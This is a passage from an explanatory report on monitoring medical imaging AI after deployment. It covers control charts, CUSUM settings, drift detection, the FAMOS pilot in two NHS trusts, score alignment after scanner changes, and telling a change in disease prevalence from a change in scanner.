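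The product and all five networks missed the same 117 haemorrhages, which make up 22% of those the product missed. These are the most dangerous misses, because full agreement would reassure the radiologist. Many of the errors shared by all the models involved very small haemorrhages, or features such as calcium deposits that look like blood. In this sample, a unanimous "no haemorrhage" was wrong 12% of the time. At the hospital's usual haemorrhage rate of 17%, rather than the sample's 45%, it would be wrong about 3% of the time.

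Fang and colleagues then marked some answers as doubtful and calculated the effect of having radiologists review them, assuming the radiologists were always right. A "haemorrhage" answer was doubtful if at most two networks agreed with it, and a "no haemorrhage" answer only if none did. The benefit depended on how common haemorrhages were. If 5% of patients had one, reviewing the doubtful "haemorrhage" answers would raise the accuracy of those answers by 38%, with needless reviews in 0.14% of cases. For "no haemorrhage" answers, accuracy would rise by 0.41%, with needless reviews in 1.4%.

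The ensemble needs no labels while it runs, but training it takes thousands of labelled scans. Its ability to find errors levelled off at about 10,000 training studies and four or five networks. The method assumes that the networks don't make the same mistakes as the product, which is hard to check because Fang and colleagues don't know whether the manufacturer trained the product on the same public scans. They suggest tracking agreement over time to detect shifts, but their results concern single cases. A scanner change that made all six models miss small haemorrhages could increase agreement.

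### Why every estimate needs an assumption

All of these methods need an assumption, because unlabelled scans alone can't determine the accuracy of every model. Two explanations of a shift can fit the unlabelled scans equally well, as an epidemic and a change of patients did for the pneumonia model, but give some images different probabilities of disease. A model that flags exactly the images to which the first explanation gives the higher probability is more accurate if the first explanation is true than if the second is, and the scans can't show which one is true. A method that always found the right accuracy would therefore have to work out the probability of disease for every image, which is enough to make the best possible diagnosis without the model.

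A hospital therefore needs information from outside the scans, such as a record of a new machine or news of an epidemic, to decide which estimate to believe.

A developer can also prepare for a particular shift in advance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses a generative model to make images look like they came from a different scanner, then measures how performance changes. In every chest X-ray scanner comparison, the method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall. The method relies on the generator changing the scanner's effect on the image without adding or removing signs of disease.

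Sometimes there is no score to work with. Some newer models answer questions about an X-ray in words and return only "present" or "absent" for each finding, which rules out expected counts and ATC. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, tested three such models on X-rays from three hospitals and estimated how often their answers matched each hospital's labels. They used between 25 and 200 labelled answers from the hospital in question. One of their best estimators combines these with experience from the other hospitals:

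estimated agreement = (y + α) / (n + α + β)

In this formula, y is the number of correct answers on n labelled local scans, and α and β count the other hospitals' results as if they were extra correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the model was right 80% of the time elsewhere, and this counts as much as ten local labels, so α = 8 and β = 2. If the model is right on 5 of 10 local scans, the estimate is 13/20, or 65%. If it is right on 50 of 100, the estimate is 58/110, or 53%. A wrong assumption about the other hospitals matters less as local labels accumulate, but more unlabelled scans would not correct it.

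The formula still understated the uncertainty. Its 95% intervals contained the true result in 87% of cases, and less often at the hardest hospital. Yu and colleagues conclude that a hospital has to measure agreement itself, and measure it again if it changes how it queries the model.

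## Monitoring scans over time: control charts and a pilot in two NHS trusts

The tests and estimates described so far each cover a single window of scans. A hospital has to repeat them for as long as it uses the model, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. If nothing has changed, a hospital that runs one test a day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year and has a 21% chance of getting through 30 days without one.

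A stricter alarm goes off by chance less often, but it takes longer to detect a real shift. Suppose again that a clinic replaces its older Hologic machine, raising the model's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%, and that it tests 100 scans a day. An alarm at 11 or more flags goes off by chance on one day in 20, and after the switch it goes off about every second day. An alarm at 15 or more flags goes off by chance about once in 670 days, but after the switch it goes off on only one day in eight.

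When a test is repeated over time, two averages are more useful than the significance level and power of a single test. The average time to a false alarm is how long the detector runs before raising an alarm when nothing has shifted. The average detection delay is the time between a shift and the alarm. For the clinic, an alarm at 11 flags has an average time to a false alarm of 20 days and an average delay of two days. Raising the threshold to 15 flags increases these to 670 days and eight days. A hospital can use the first average to estimate how many false alarms it would investigate each year, and the second to estimate how many patients would be scanned before a shift is detected.

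### Adding up small deviations

The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single point lies too far from the average, usually more than three standard deviations (roughly three times the typical distance from the average). It checks each point separately, so ten slightly high days in a row may not trigger it.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds the deviations together. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), use this version:

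high sum today = max(0, high sum yesterday + x − μ − K)

low sum today = max(0, low sum yesterday + μ − x − K)

Here x is today's measurement and μ is its normal average. K is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Taking the larger of the result and 0 keeps a long run of low values from cancelling out a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit, H.

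The Scottish software upgrade shows how this works. Each mammography machine in Aberdeen screened about 70 women a week. On the old software the AI's monthly recall rate was around 11%, and in the lowest month after the upgrade it was 24%. With 70 women, chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. Common settings are half a standard deviation for K, which is 1.9 points here, and four standard deviations for H, which is 15 points. The weekly counts in this table are invented to match the two recall rates:

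| Week | Flagged, of 70 | Recall rate | High sum | Low sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.6% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 14.3% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5, first after the upgrade | 17 | 24.3% | 11.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 22.9% | 21.4 | 0 |

The high sum passes 15 in week 6, so the alarm comes two weeks after the upgrade. A Shewhart chart would have been faster, because the recall rate exceeded its 22.2% limit in week 5. CUSUM detects small changes faster. If the upgrade had raised the recall rate only to 14%, the CUSUM chart would have taken about 12 weeks on average and the Shewhart chart about 30. The clinic would need a separate chart for each machine, since the upgrades happened on different dates.

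After an alarm, the sums return to their starting value, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains. The paper also describes a third kind of chart, the exponentially weighted moving average, which plots an average of all values so far, with more weight on recent ones.

### Choosing the two settings

K determines which size of change the chart detects best, and H determines how much evidence an alarm requires. Researchers usually express both in standard deviations, as k and h. The usual choice for k is half the change one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a change of one standard deviation.

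Prathapan and colleagues, half of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measured the trade-off in three experiments. The first used simulated daily performance figures that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, a change of 0.6 standard deviations. In the second, the AUC of a small classifier fell by the same amount on artificial data, and the delays were similar. The third used mammograms of 12,800 cancer-free women from Emory University's collection and the model that won a public cancer detection contest. The model read 100 examinations a day. After 60 days, the researchers began passing the images through a noise-removing filter, and its specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, about 1.6 standard deviations. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. The table shows the first and the third.

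| Change | h | k | Average detection delay | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 standard deviations (simulated) | 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
| | 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| | 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| | 5 | 1 | 424 days | 62,519 days |
| 1.6 standard deviations (mammograms) | 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| | 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| | 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
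| | 5 | 1 | 8.9 days | no false alarms |

With k = 1, the chart subtracts more each day than a change of 0.6 standard deviations adds, so the sum reaches the limit only through a chance run of large deviations. This explains the delays of 184 and 424 days. For the larger change, raising h from 4 to 5 adds one day of delay and cuts the rate of false alarms to less than a third, which looks worthwhile. The very long times between false alarms for mammograms are rough estimates, because each run had only 60 days before the change. The figure of 14,979 days comes from about four false alarms across all 1,000 runs.

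If each chart gives a false alarm every 285 days on average, a hospital with ten models and five charts for each would have one about every six days, so it has to choose the settings with all of its charts in mind. FDA staff have published a free tool for choosing the settings of a single chart. According to the FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*, the user enters an acceptable false alarm rate, and the tool returns suitable settings and the expected delay in detecting a change. The documentation says that using the tool implies no FDA endorsement.

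The mammogram experiment also shows that a performance chart can raise a harmless alarm, in this case because the model's specificity had improved. The filter might also have hidden faint cancers, but the researchers could not check this because they used only cancer-free women. The collection had too few cancers to chart sensitivity.

### Which charts need labels

To chart specificity, a hospital has to know which patients were healthy, and in screening that takes years. In their later study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) instead charted the share of scans that the model calls negative, which requires no labels. For a change of 1.5 standard deviations, the average detection delay was five days and the average time to a false alarm was 293 days, about the same as for specificity. With 40 scans a day and the right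 settings, they expect almost no false alarms in 60 days.

In screening, almost everyone is healthy, so the share of all scans left unflagged is nearly the same as specificity. In the Swiss mammography data, the product left 81.8% of the cancer-free mammograms unflagged, and 81.4% of all mammograms. Sensitivity has no such substitute. If the product had stopped flagging cancers altogether, the unflagged share would have risen only from 81.4% to 81.9%, a change that no chart with a reasonable false alarm rate would detect quickly.

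A CUSUM chart also needs a starting period in which the model works normally, to set the average and standard deviation, but the scans may already have shifted by then. When Kelly and colleagues switched on Google's system in London, the scans already differed from those used to set its threshold. A chart averaging the first month there would have had the high recall rate as its baseline. The average should therefore come from the reference set, even if the standard deviation has to come from the hospital.

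### Charting the images

Control charts can also track the images themselves. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled images to turn each image into a list of features. They then measured how similar each image's features were to the average for the training images, and charted the daily mean of that similarity. The charted scans needed no labels.

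The experiments simulated a clinic that receives 100 images a day for two months. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were of the wrong kind. In the second, the share rose to between 2% and 5%, depending on the experiment.

| Wrong images added | CUSUM chart | Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|
| CT slices in the wrong orientation | Alarm two days after the change | One alarm, on day 34 |
| Other kinds of scan among chest X-rays | Alarm on day 31, with no delay | Points close to the limit |
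| Children's X-rays among adults' | Fast alarm, but also false alarms before the change | Not reported |

The Shewhart chart did badly because three or four odd images among 100 barely change the daily average. Applied to one image at a time, the same three-standard-deviation rule caught 98% of the other kinds of scan, which were obviously wrong, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of chest X-rays. It was much worse at telling children's X-rays from adults', catching 85% of the children's and wrongly flagging 15% of the adults'. Out of 100 X-rays a day, it would flag about 15 if all the patients were adults and about 18 if four were children. That difference is too small to notice in one day, but it adds up over a week.

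The results depended on the features. With features from an autoencoder, the rule caught only 1.4% of the CT slices in the wrong orientation. The alarms also don't show what caused them. The children's X-rays came from a different collection, so the chart may have responded to the hospital or its imaging technique instead of the patients' age, as Zamzmi and colleagues point out. Two months is also too short to show how often such a chart raises false alarms, because a chart that raises one every 285 days on average would usually get through the first month without a false alarm.

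### Testing after every scan

A hospital that doesn't want to wait for a full day's scans can use a rolling window, in which each new scan replaces the oldest one and the test runs again. With a window of 100, two consecutive tests share 99 scans. If the first test raised no alarm, the second probably won't either, so the chance of a false alarm at each later step is lower than the hospital intended, by an unknown amount. This also makes the detector slower to detect a real shift.

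Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, solve this by simulation:

1. Draw many artificial streams of scans from the reference set, so that none of them contains a shift.
2. Set the first alarm threshold so that the desired share of streams exceeds it, such as one in 5,000.
3. Remove the streams that raised an alarm, and set the next threshold in the same way using the rest.
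4. Continue until the window contains no scans from the first test. From then on, the threshold stays the same.

In simulations, an earlier detector's average time to a false alarm was off by up to 30% in either direction. With the new thresholds, the error was about 1%. The new thresholds also make a false alarm equally likely at every step, so an alarm can be interpreted the same way in the first week as in the tenth month.

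They then tried the method on microscope images of lymph node tissue. The reference set had 20,000 images from three hospitals. An autoencoder reduced each image to 32 numbers, and an MMD test compared a rolling window of 100 images with the reference set. They aimed for one false alarm in 5,000 images and measured one in 4,949. When images began arriving from a fourth hospital, the alarm came after 52.8 images on average, when about half the window was from the new hospital.

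Each step is one image, so a department producing 100 images a day would get a false alarm every 50 days, or about seven a year, and would detect the new hospital within a day. The real false alarm rate would probably be higher than one in 5,000, because the calculation treats the images as independent, but images cut from one slide resemble each other, as photographs of one patient do.

### Merging many signals into one number

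A monitor can chart much more than a recall rate. A scan's header records the patient's age and sex, the machine and the exposure, and a model can score each scan for many findings. CheXstray, Soin and colleagues' chest X-ray monitor, reduces all of these to one number in four steps.

1. Collect the X-rays of the last 30 days and compare them with the reference set, one measurement at a time. Numerical measurements, such as age, model scores and image features, get a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Categories, such as sex or the direction of the beam, get a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with the expected ones.
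2. Keep the size of each difference and discard the p-value, which the developers found noisy.
3. Subtract the difference that is usual for that measurement and divide by its usual standard deviation, so that all measurements have the same scale.
4. Multiply each result by a weight and add them up. The weight is the strength of the correlation between that measurement and the model's AUC on labelled validation data.

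For example, suppose the distance between the two groups' age distributions is normally 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and this month it is 0.08. That is three standard deviations above normal, so with a weight of 0.6 it adds 1.8. If the distance for the model's scores is one standard deviation above normal and has a weight of 0.9, it adds 0.9, making the total 2.7. CheXstray reverses the sign, so the number falls as the X-rays become less like the reference set.

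Soin and colleagues tested it on a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. When they added side views, which the model had not been trained on, the AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the number fell to about −4. With only side views, the AUC was about 0.75 and the number about −8. Children's X-rays lowered the number much more than the AUC. The developers consider that desirable, because regulators rarely clear such models for children.

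In another test, the developers replaced the X-rays with ones that were difficult for the model. The weighted number followed the fall in AUC closely, while an unweighted version hardly distinguished the good streams from the bad. This comparison favours the weighted version because the developers had calculated the weights on validation windows that included X-rays chosen for the same kind of difficulty. A new scanner could affect other measurements, and the weights would then be wrong. All the shifts were simulated, and the study doesn't give an average time to a false alarm.

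### The FAMOS pilot

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a monitoring system at two NHS trusts, organizations that run groups of hospitals. FAMOS is part of a platform made by Newton's Tree, a company with which some of the study's authors are affiliated. "Federated" means that each trust processes its own scans and shares only summary results, which appear on a central dashboard. Two commercial products for reading chest X-rays ran on the platform, and neither vendor updated its product during the study.

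The pilot was a simulation with stored X-rays, and the results did not affect any patient's care. The researchers chose the X-rays to include at least 400 from each of several groups, such as inpatients, people under 60 and images with artefacts, so the stream did not have a hospital's usual mix or order of patients. The platform processed 898 X-rays at the first trust and 564 at the second, and results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

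FAMOS monitored three signals: the images, the products' findings, and how often human readers agreed with the products.

The researchers used a public neural network to turn each X-ray into features, then reduced the features to 27 combinations that held 88% of the variation. For each X-ray they calculated Hotelling's T², which measures how far the X-ray lies from the average, taking into account how much each combination normally varies. They counted the 78 of 898 X-rays with a T² above 53.3 as outliers.

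That count depends almost entirely on how the researchers set the cut-off. They drew 1,000 random samples from the same 898 X-rays, found the value that 10% of each sample exceeded, and took a high value from those 1,000 results. The cut-off therefore lies slightly above the 90th percentile of the 898 X-rays, so slightly fewer than 90 of them must exceed it. Even 898 perfect X-rays would produce about 80 outliers. The method also can't detect a shift, because it compares the X-rays with each other instead of with a separate reference set. If every X-ray had come from a faulty machine, the number of outliers would have been much the same.

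The flagged X-rays could still be worth looking at. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of them had image quality problems, but they give the causes for 66 X-rays instead of 78. Of these, 43 had poor positioning, 16 showed implants or other medical devices, and 12 had artefacts, with some X-rays in more than one category. Retaking the image can correct poor positioning, but a pacemaker would still appear in the new image. They don't report how many of the other 820 X-rays had the same problems, so it isn't clear that the method finds poor images better than a random check would.

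For each finding a product could report, the researchers used an initial set of X-rays to estimate the probability of a positive result from the patient's age and sex. CUSUM charts then compared these probabilities with the product's actual results. The chart for excess findings tests whether the odds of a positive result have doubled. Each positive result adds log(2/(1 + p)) to the sum and each negative result subtracts log(1 + p), where p is the expected probability. If p is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10, so the sum tends to rise once the product reports the finding in more than about 14% of patients. A second chart tests whether the odds have halved.

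This adjustment improves on a plain chart of the recall rate because a month with many elderly patients doesn't by itself raise an alarm. It covers only age and sex, so a change from outpatients to inpatients could still raise one.

For each finding, the researchers simulated 5,000 streams with no change and set the limit so that about 5% of them crossed it. This gave each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study. The first product's charts raised three alarms, for too many reports of one kind of lung opacity and too few of a calcified aortic arch and of an unfolded aorta. The second product's charts raised one, for too many reports of masses in the middle of the chest.

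The researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. Each of the two products had two charts per finding, so 20 findings per product would make 80 charts and about four expected false alarms. The researchers saw four alarms and didn't investigate them further, so it isn't known whether any were real.

**Agreement with human readers.** At each trust, four readers reviewed 180 X-rays apiece in ten sessions over three months. For each X-ray, they accepted or rejected the product's list of findings as a whole. The aim was to detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking.

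At the first trust, agreement started at about 72% and did not change significantly. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. The readers at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were senior trainees who fitted it around clinical work. Luis and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the difference. But no individual reader's CUSUM chart crossed its limits at either trust. The pilot had no reference diagnoses to compare with, so the rise could mean that readers had stopped checking carefully, or that they had learned when to trust the product.

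This signal matters for monitoring because hospitals often use readers' decisions in place of labels. For instance, Kelly and colleagues reset their threshold to match the human recall rate. If readers start to follow the AI, their agreement with it stays high even when it gets worse.

The results for images and findings come from the first trust only, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team tried to extract the second trust's data too late. Luis and colleagues call for longer storage. CUSUM charts also need this, since an alarm may depend on scans from months earlier.

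The pilot shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring on commercial products inside its own network. The pilot contained no known shift, so it can't show whether the charts would detect one, or how quickly. The charts raised few alarms, which Luis and colleagues see as a sign that the system won't overwhelm staff, but a system that missed most shifts would also raise few alarms.

### Monitoring in routine use

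Luis and colleagues summarize three programmes in which healthcare providers already monitor the models their staff use. The Mayo Clinic runs daily, weekly and annual checks of how much staff use each model, how it fails, whether its data have shifted and what users say about it. Stanford monitors whether its systems run properly, how well they perform and what effect they have, and has formal procedures for acting on the results. Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, tracks the technical reliability of its tools and how radiologists work with them.

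The Mayo Clinic's experience suggests that breaking the data down matters as much as checking it often. Staff traced the artery model's crashes to the new CT scanners only after pooling a year of cases. A weekly chart of the crash rate for each type of scanner would probably have revealed the cause much earlier, without needing labels, because a crash is obvious.

A simple fixed limit can also miss such a problem. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a product whose monitors counted, each month, the examinations with no output and those in which the AI had analysed only some of the four images. They advised the developer to investigate if either kind of failure exceeded 10%. Under that rule, failures could rise from 1% to 9% without an alarm, whereas a control chart with a 1% baseline would show the rise at once, given enough examinations.

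Labels arrive much sooner in radiotherapy, where experts check the AI's outlines of organs before treatment. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control-chart rules to such outlines across a whole department. One rule, which looks for a lasting change in level, detected a shift for the humerus (upper arm bone). The rules detected no other change that the researchers could link to new kinds of scan or to automation bias. The researchers suggest charting each member of staff separately, since one person who has stopped correcting the outlines would hardly change the department's average.

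## Telling a new scanner from a change in disease, and recalibrating without labels

A control chart can show that a model has started to flag more scans, but not why, and the right correction depends on the cause. The pneumonia model from the first section, which looks for a certain shadow, went from flagging 170 of every 1,000 X-rays to flagging 310. An epidemic or a change of patients would explain the rise, and so would a new scanner:

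| Cause | Patients with pneumonia, per 1,000 | Correct flags, of 310 | Chance that a flagged patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An epidemic | 300 | 240 | 77% |
| More patients with shadows of every kind, in the old proportions | 163 | 146 | 47% |
| A new scanner that adds false shadows to healthy patients' X-rays | 100 | 80 | 26% |

The model's scores should go up in the first case, stay the same in the second and go down in the third. Mélanie Roschewitz of Imperial College London led two studies on this problem. One presents a way to correct the scores after a scanner change, and the other tries to tell from unlabelled scans whether the images or the disease changed.

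### Matching the new scores to the old ones

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction called unsupervised prediction alignment. It replaces each score from the new scanner with the score that has the same rank on the reference set:

1. Run the model on the reference set and on a batch of unlabelled scans from the new scanner.
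2. For each of the two sets, calculate the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scans at or below each score. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the same two curves.
3. Replace each new score with the reference score that has the same cumulative share, using straight lines to fill the gaps between known scores.

Here it is with five scans in each set:

| Share of scans at or below the score | Reference score | New scanner's score |
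|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model flags one of the five reference scans but two of the five new ones. Alignment lowers 0.60 to 0.40 and 0.90 to 0.80, so only one new scan stays above the threshold. If a later scan from the new machine scores 0.50, halfway between 0.40 and 0.60, its aligned score is 0.30, halfway between their aligned scores of 0.20 and 0.40.

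Alignment therefore always brings the share of flagged scans back to its level on the reference set. Kelly and colleagues did something similar in London when they moved their threshold towards the human recall rate, but alignment corrects every score. This matters when doctors use the score itself, for example to decide whose scan to read first. Roschewitz and colleagues measured the calibration error, the average gap between the model's scores and how often they were right. It was 0.13 on the reference set, 0.29 on a new scanner and 0.14 after alignment.

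### Results on mammograms and tissue slides

They trained a network on 12,285 British breast screening cases, with extra cancers added, and set its threshold on 3,221 cases from Hologic machines so that sensitivity equalled specificity. The test cases came from machines made by three other manufacturers. Each run used 1,000 unlabelled cases for alignment and 2,500 different ones for testing, and they repeated the draw 500 times. They also tested a tumour detector on microscope images of lymph nodes from two hospitals that stained their slides differently from the training hospitals.

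The table shows Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| New images | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto mammograms, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens mammograms, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE mammograms, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

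On the Giotto machines, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 65% to 83%. In the other four rows the index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) barely changed, but alignment still largely restored the intended balance between the two. The index doesn't reflect that balance because it weights them equally. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. A model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 7 cancers and wrongly flags 99 women. With 80% for both, it finds 8 cancers and wrongly flags 198 women. The index is 0.6 in both cases.

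The largest improvement is the hardest to interpret because the manufacturer and the population changed together. All the Giotto mammograms came from Hungary and all the others from Britain. In the *Peer Review File*, the team accepted that the two populations might differ in other ways, but pointed out that alignment had still restored the balance.

Alignment worked well with as few as 250 cases (1,000 images) from the new scanner. With 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases, the results were stable and close to the best the method could achieve. Roschewitz and colleagues expect many screening sites to collect 500 cases within days, but it could take longer because each scanner needs its own alignment. Each scanner in Aberdeen screened about 70 women a week, and at that rate it would take three to four weeks to reach 250 cases and about seven to reach 500.

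They also simulated changes over time. In one simulation, a new scanner gradually replaced the old one. In another, a service added a second scanner and grew from 250 cases a week to 500. In a third, they imitated a software upgrade by sharpening the images. Every week they refitted the alignment for each scanner, using its scans from the previous two weeks. Without alignment, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially, but with it the balance stayed close to the target, apart from a small bias towards sensitivity. The correction lags behind a sudden upgrade, because the alignment uses only scans made with the old software in the first week afterwards, and half of the scans it uses in the second week are still from the old software.

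### What alignment does in an epidemic

Alignment assumes that the disease is about as common in the new scans as in the reference set. If the pneumonia model's extra flags come from an epidemic, this assumption does serious harm. Suppose the scores vary slightly from one shadow to the next, in a way that has nothing to do with who is ill. Alignment lowers the scores until the model flags 170 X-rays again:

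| Per 1,000 patients | Before the epidemic | Epidemic, scores unchanged | Epidemic, scores aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged | 170 | 310 | 170 |
| Flagged and ill | 80 | 240 | about 132 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 44% |

The model was working as well as before, but the correction made it miss 168 patients instead of 60. The number of flags would look normal throughout. A hospital that aligns its scores continuously should therefore base its control charts on the original scores, because a chart of the aligned scores would stay almost flat whatever changed.

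One peer reviewer asked how a hospital could avoid applying an automatic correction to the wrong kind of shift. In its reply, the team added an experiment with the tissue images that kept the hospitals the same and changed only the share of images showing a tumour. The further this share moved from its original value, the more alignment altered the scores, even though the scanner and staining had not changed. The team presented this as evidence that alignment can help detect prevalence shift, but it also shows that alignment changes scores that need no correction.

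They advise monitoring patient data alongside the scores and waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can look for other causes. They say a hospital should not use alignment automatically if too little is known about the cause.

Breast screening is a much safer setting for alignment than pneumonia, because even a doubling of cancers would barely change the recall rate, so alignment would undo very little. Alignment also works when the prevalence has changed by a known amount, because the hospital can first resample the reference set to match the share of ill patients in the new scans.

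### Estimating how common the disease has become

Usually nobody knows the new prevalence, but it is possible to estimate it without labels if the disease looks the same on scans as before. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend a method that dates from 2002:

1. Start from the old prevalence.
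2. Adjust each patient's score to fit the current estimate of the prevalence.
3. Average the adjusted scores and use the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the pneumonia model, the calibrated scores are 0.47 with the shadow and 0.024 without it. If 310 of 1,000 X-rays have the shadow, the average score is about 16%, compared with the old prevalence of 10%. Adjusting the scores to a prevalence of 16% raises the average to 22%. Repeating the adjustment with each new average raises it to 25%, then 28%, until it settles at 30%. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this procedure always reaches the estimate that best fits the scores.

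The adjustment in step 2 uses this formula:

new score = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

Here p is the old score, w₁ is the new prevalence divided by the old one, and w₀ is the new proportion of healthy patients divided by the old one. If the prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, w₁ is 3 and w₀ is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. The formula recalibrates a score of 0.47 to 0.77, the correct figure for an epidemic in the first table, without retraining the model.

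A simpler method uses the model's known error rates. The model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so if q is the prevalence, it flags 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) of all patients. Setting this equal to the observed share, 0.31, gives q = 0.30. This method works even when the scores are badly calibrated, because it uses only the error rates and the share of patients flagged. The iterative method needs calibrated scores, but with suitable calibration it gave better results in Alexandari and colleagues' experiments, which included retinal photographs.

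Standard calibration, which rescales all of a network's raw scores by one number, tended to leave the average score wrong. If the scores average 12% on a reference set where 10% of patients are ill, the iterative method will estimate a rise in disease when nothing has changed. Adding a separate correction for each diagnosis largely fixed this. Alexandari and colleagues also start from the average score on the reference set instead of the true prevalence there, so that unshifted scans give back the starting value.

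All these estimates assume that only the prevalence has changed. If the 310 shadows came from a new scanner, both methods would still estimate 30%, and the formula would raise the scores to 0.77 when the true probability was 0.26. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tested this mistake by changing the mix of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. When the share of patients with pneumonia rose from 3% to 20%, a correction for prevalence estimated the new share accurately and restored the model's calibration. When the share of X-rays from Philips machines rose from 40% to 90% instead, the same correction made the calibration much worse than leaving the model uncorrected. The correction also failed when both shares changed at once.

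Where experts can read scans quickly, a few labels can help identify the cause of a shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* notes that detecting a change in prevalence takes fewer labels than detecting concept shift. A random sample of 50 X-rays would include, on average, 5 patients with pneumonia at the old prevalence and 15 in the epidemic. The sample would include 10 or more such patients only about 2% of the time at the old prevalence, but 96% of the time in the epidemic. So 50 expert readings would usually be enough to tell an epidemic from a faulty scanner.

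### Identifying the type of shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues developed a way to tell the causes apart without labels. The version published in 2025 works as follows:

1. Compare the window with the reference set in two ways: a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's scores and an MMD test on image features. A Bonferroni correction covers all the p-values together. If none is significant, stop.
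2. Estimate the prevalence in the window from the model's scores.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has the estimated prevalence.
4. Repeat the feature-based test with the resampled reference set. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is prevalence shift alone.
5. If the features still differ, the images have changed, so there is covariate shift. Repeat the output-based test too. If the scores differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence shift is present as well. Otherwise, the cause is covariate shift alone.

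For step 2, they chose an estimator based on class probability matching, which *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) explains. It looks for a change in prevalence that passes a test: when the new X-rays are reweighted to undo the change, their average score equals the old prevalence. If the epidemic is real, X-rays with the shadow are now 310/170 times as common as before, so each gets a weight of 0.55, and each one without it gets a weight of 1.2. The old scores, averaged with these weights, come to 10%, which matches the old prevalence and confirms the estimate of 30%.

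In an epidemic, 30% of patients in both the resampled reference set and the window have pneumonia, and the features match. After a scanner change, the estimated prevalence will be wrong, but this rarely matters in step 4. All the reference X-rays still come from the old scanner, so resampling them doesn't remove the difference in the images.

Two steps are weaker than the overall accuracy suggests. In the longer version of the study, Roschewitz and colleagues resample by discarding reference scans. If 80 of 2,000 reference X-rays show pneumonia, matching a prevalence of 20% leaves at most 400 scans, 80 with pneumonia and 320 healthy. With so many fewer scans, the test in step 4 may miss a subtle scanner change that it would have detected with all 2,000. The method would then attribute the shift to prevalence alone.

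The other weakness is in step 5, which uses the scores to decide whether the prevalence has changed too. If a new scanner raised scores in much the same pattern as an epidemic would, step 5 could wrongly conclude that the prevalence had also changed. A conference reviewer similarly objected that a change in scores might come from the disease or from the model performing badly on new images. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they also use the features. The features do help detect a change in the images, but step 5 still depends on the scores.

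### Output-based and feature-based tests detect different shifts

The method needs both tests because each one misses shifts that the other detects. These are the detection rates for windows of 1,000 chest X-rays from the Spanish hospital, which Roschewitz and colleagues gave in their reply to the reviewers:

| Change | Output-based test | Feature-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, from 4% to 20% of patients | 100% | 65% |
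| Women, from 51% to 25% of patients | 5% | 100% |
| Philips machines, from 42% to 25% of X-rays | 75% | 100% |

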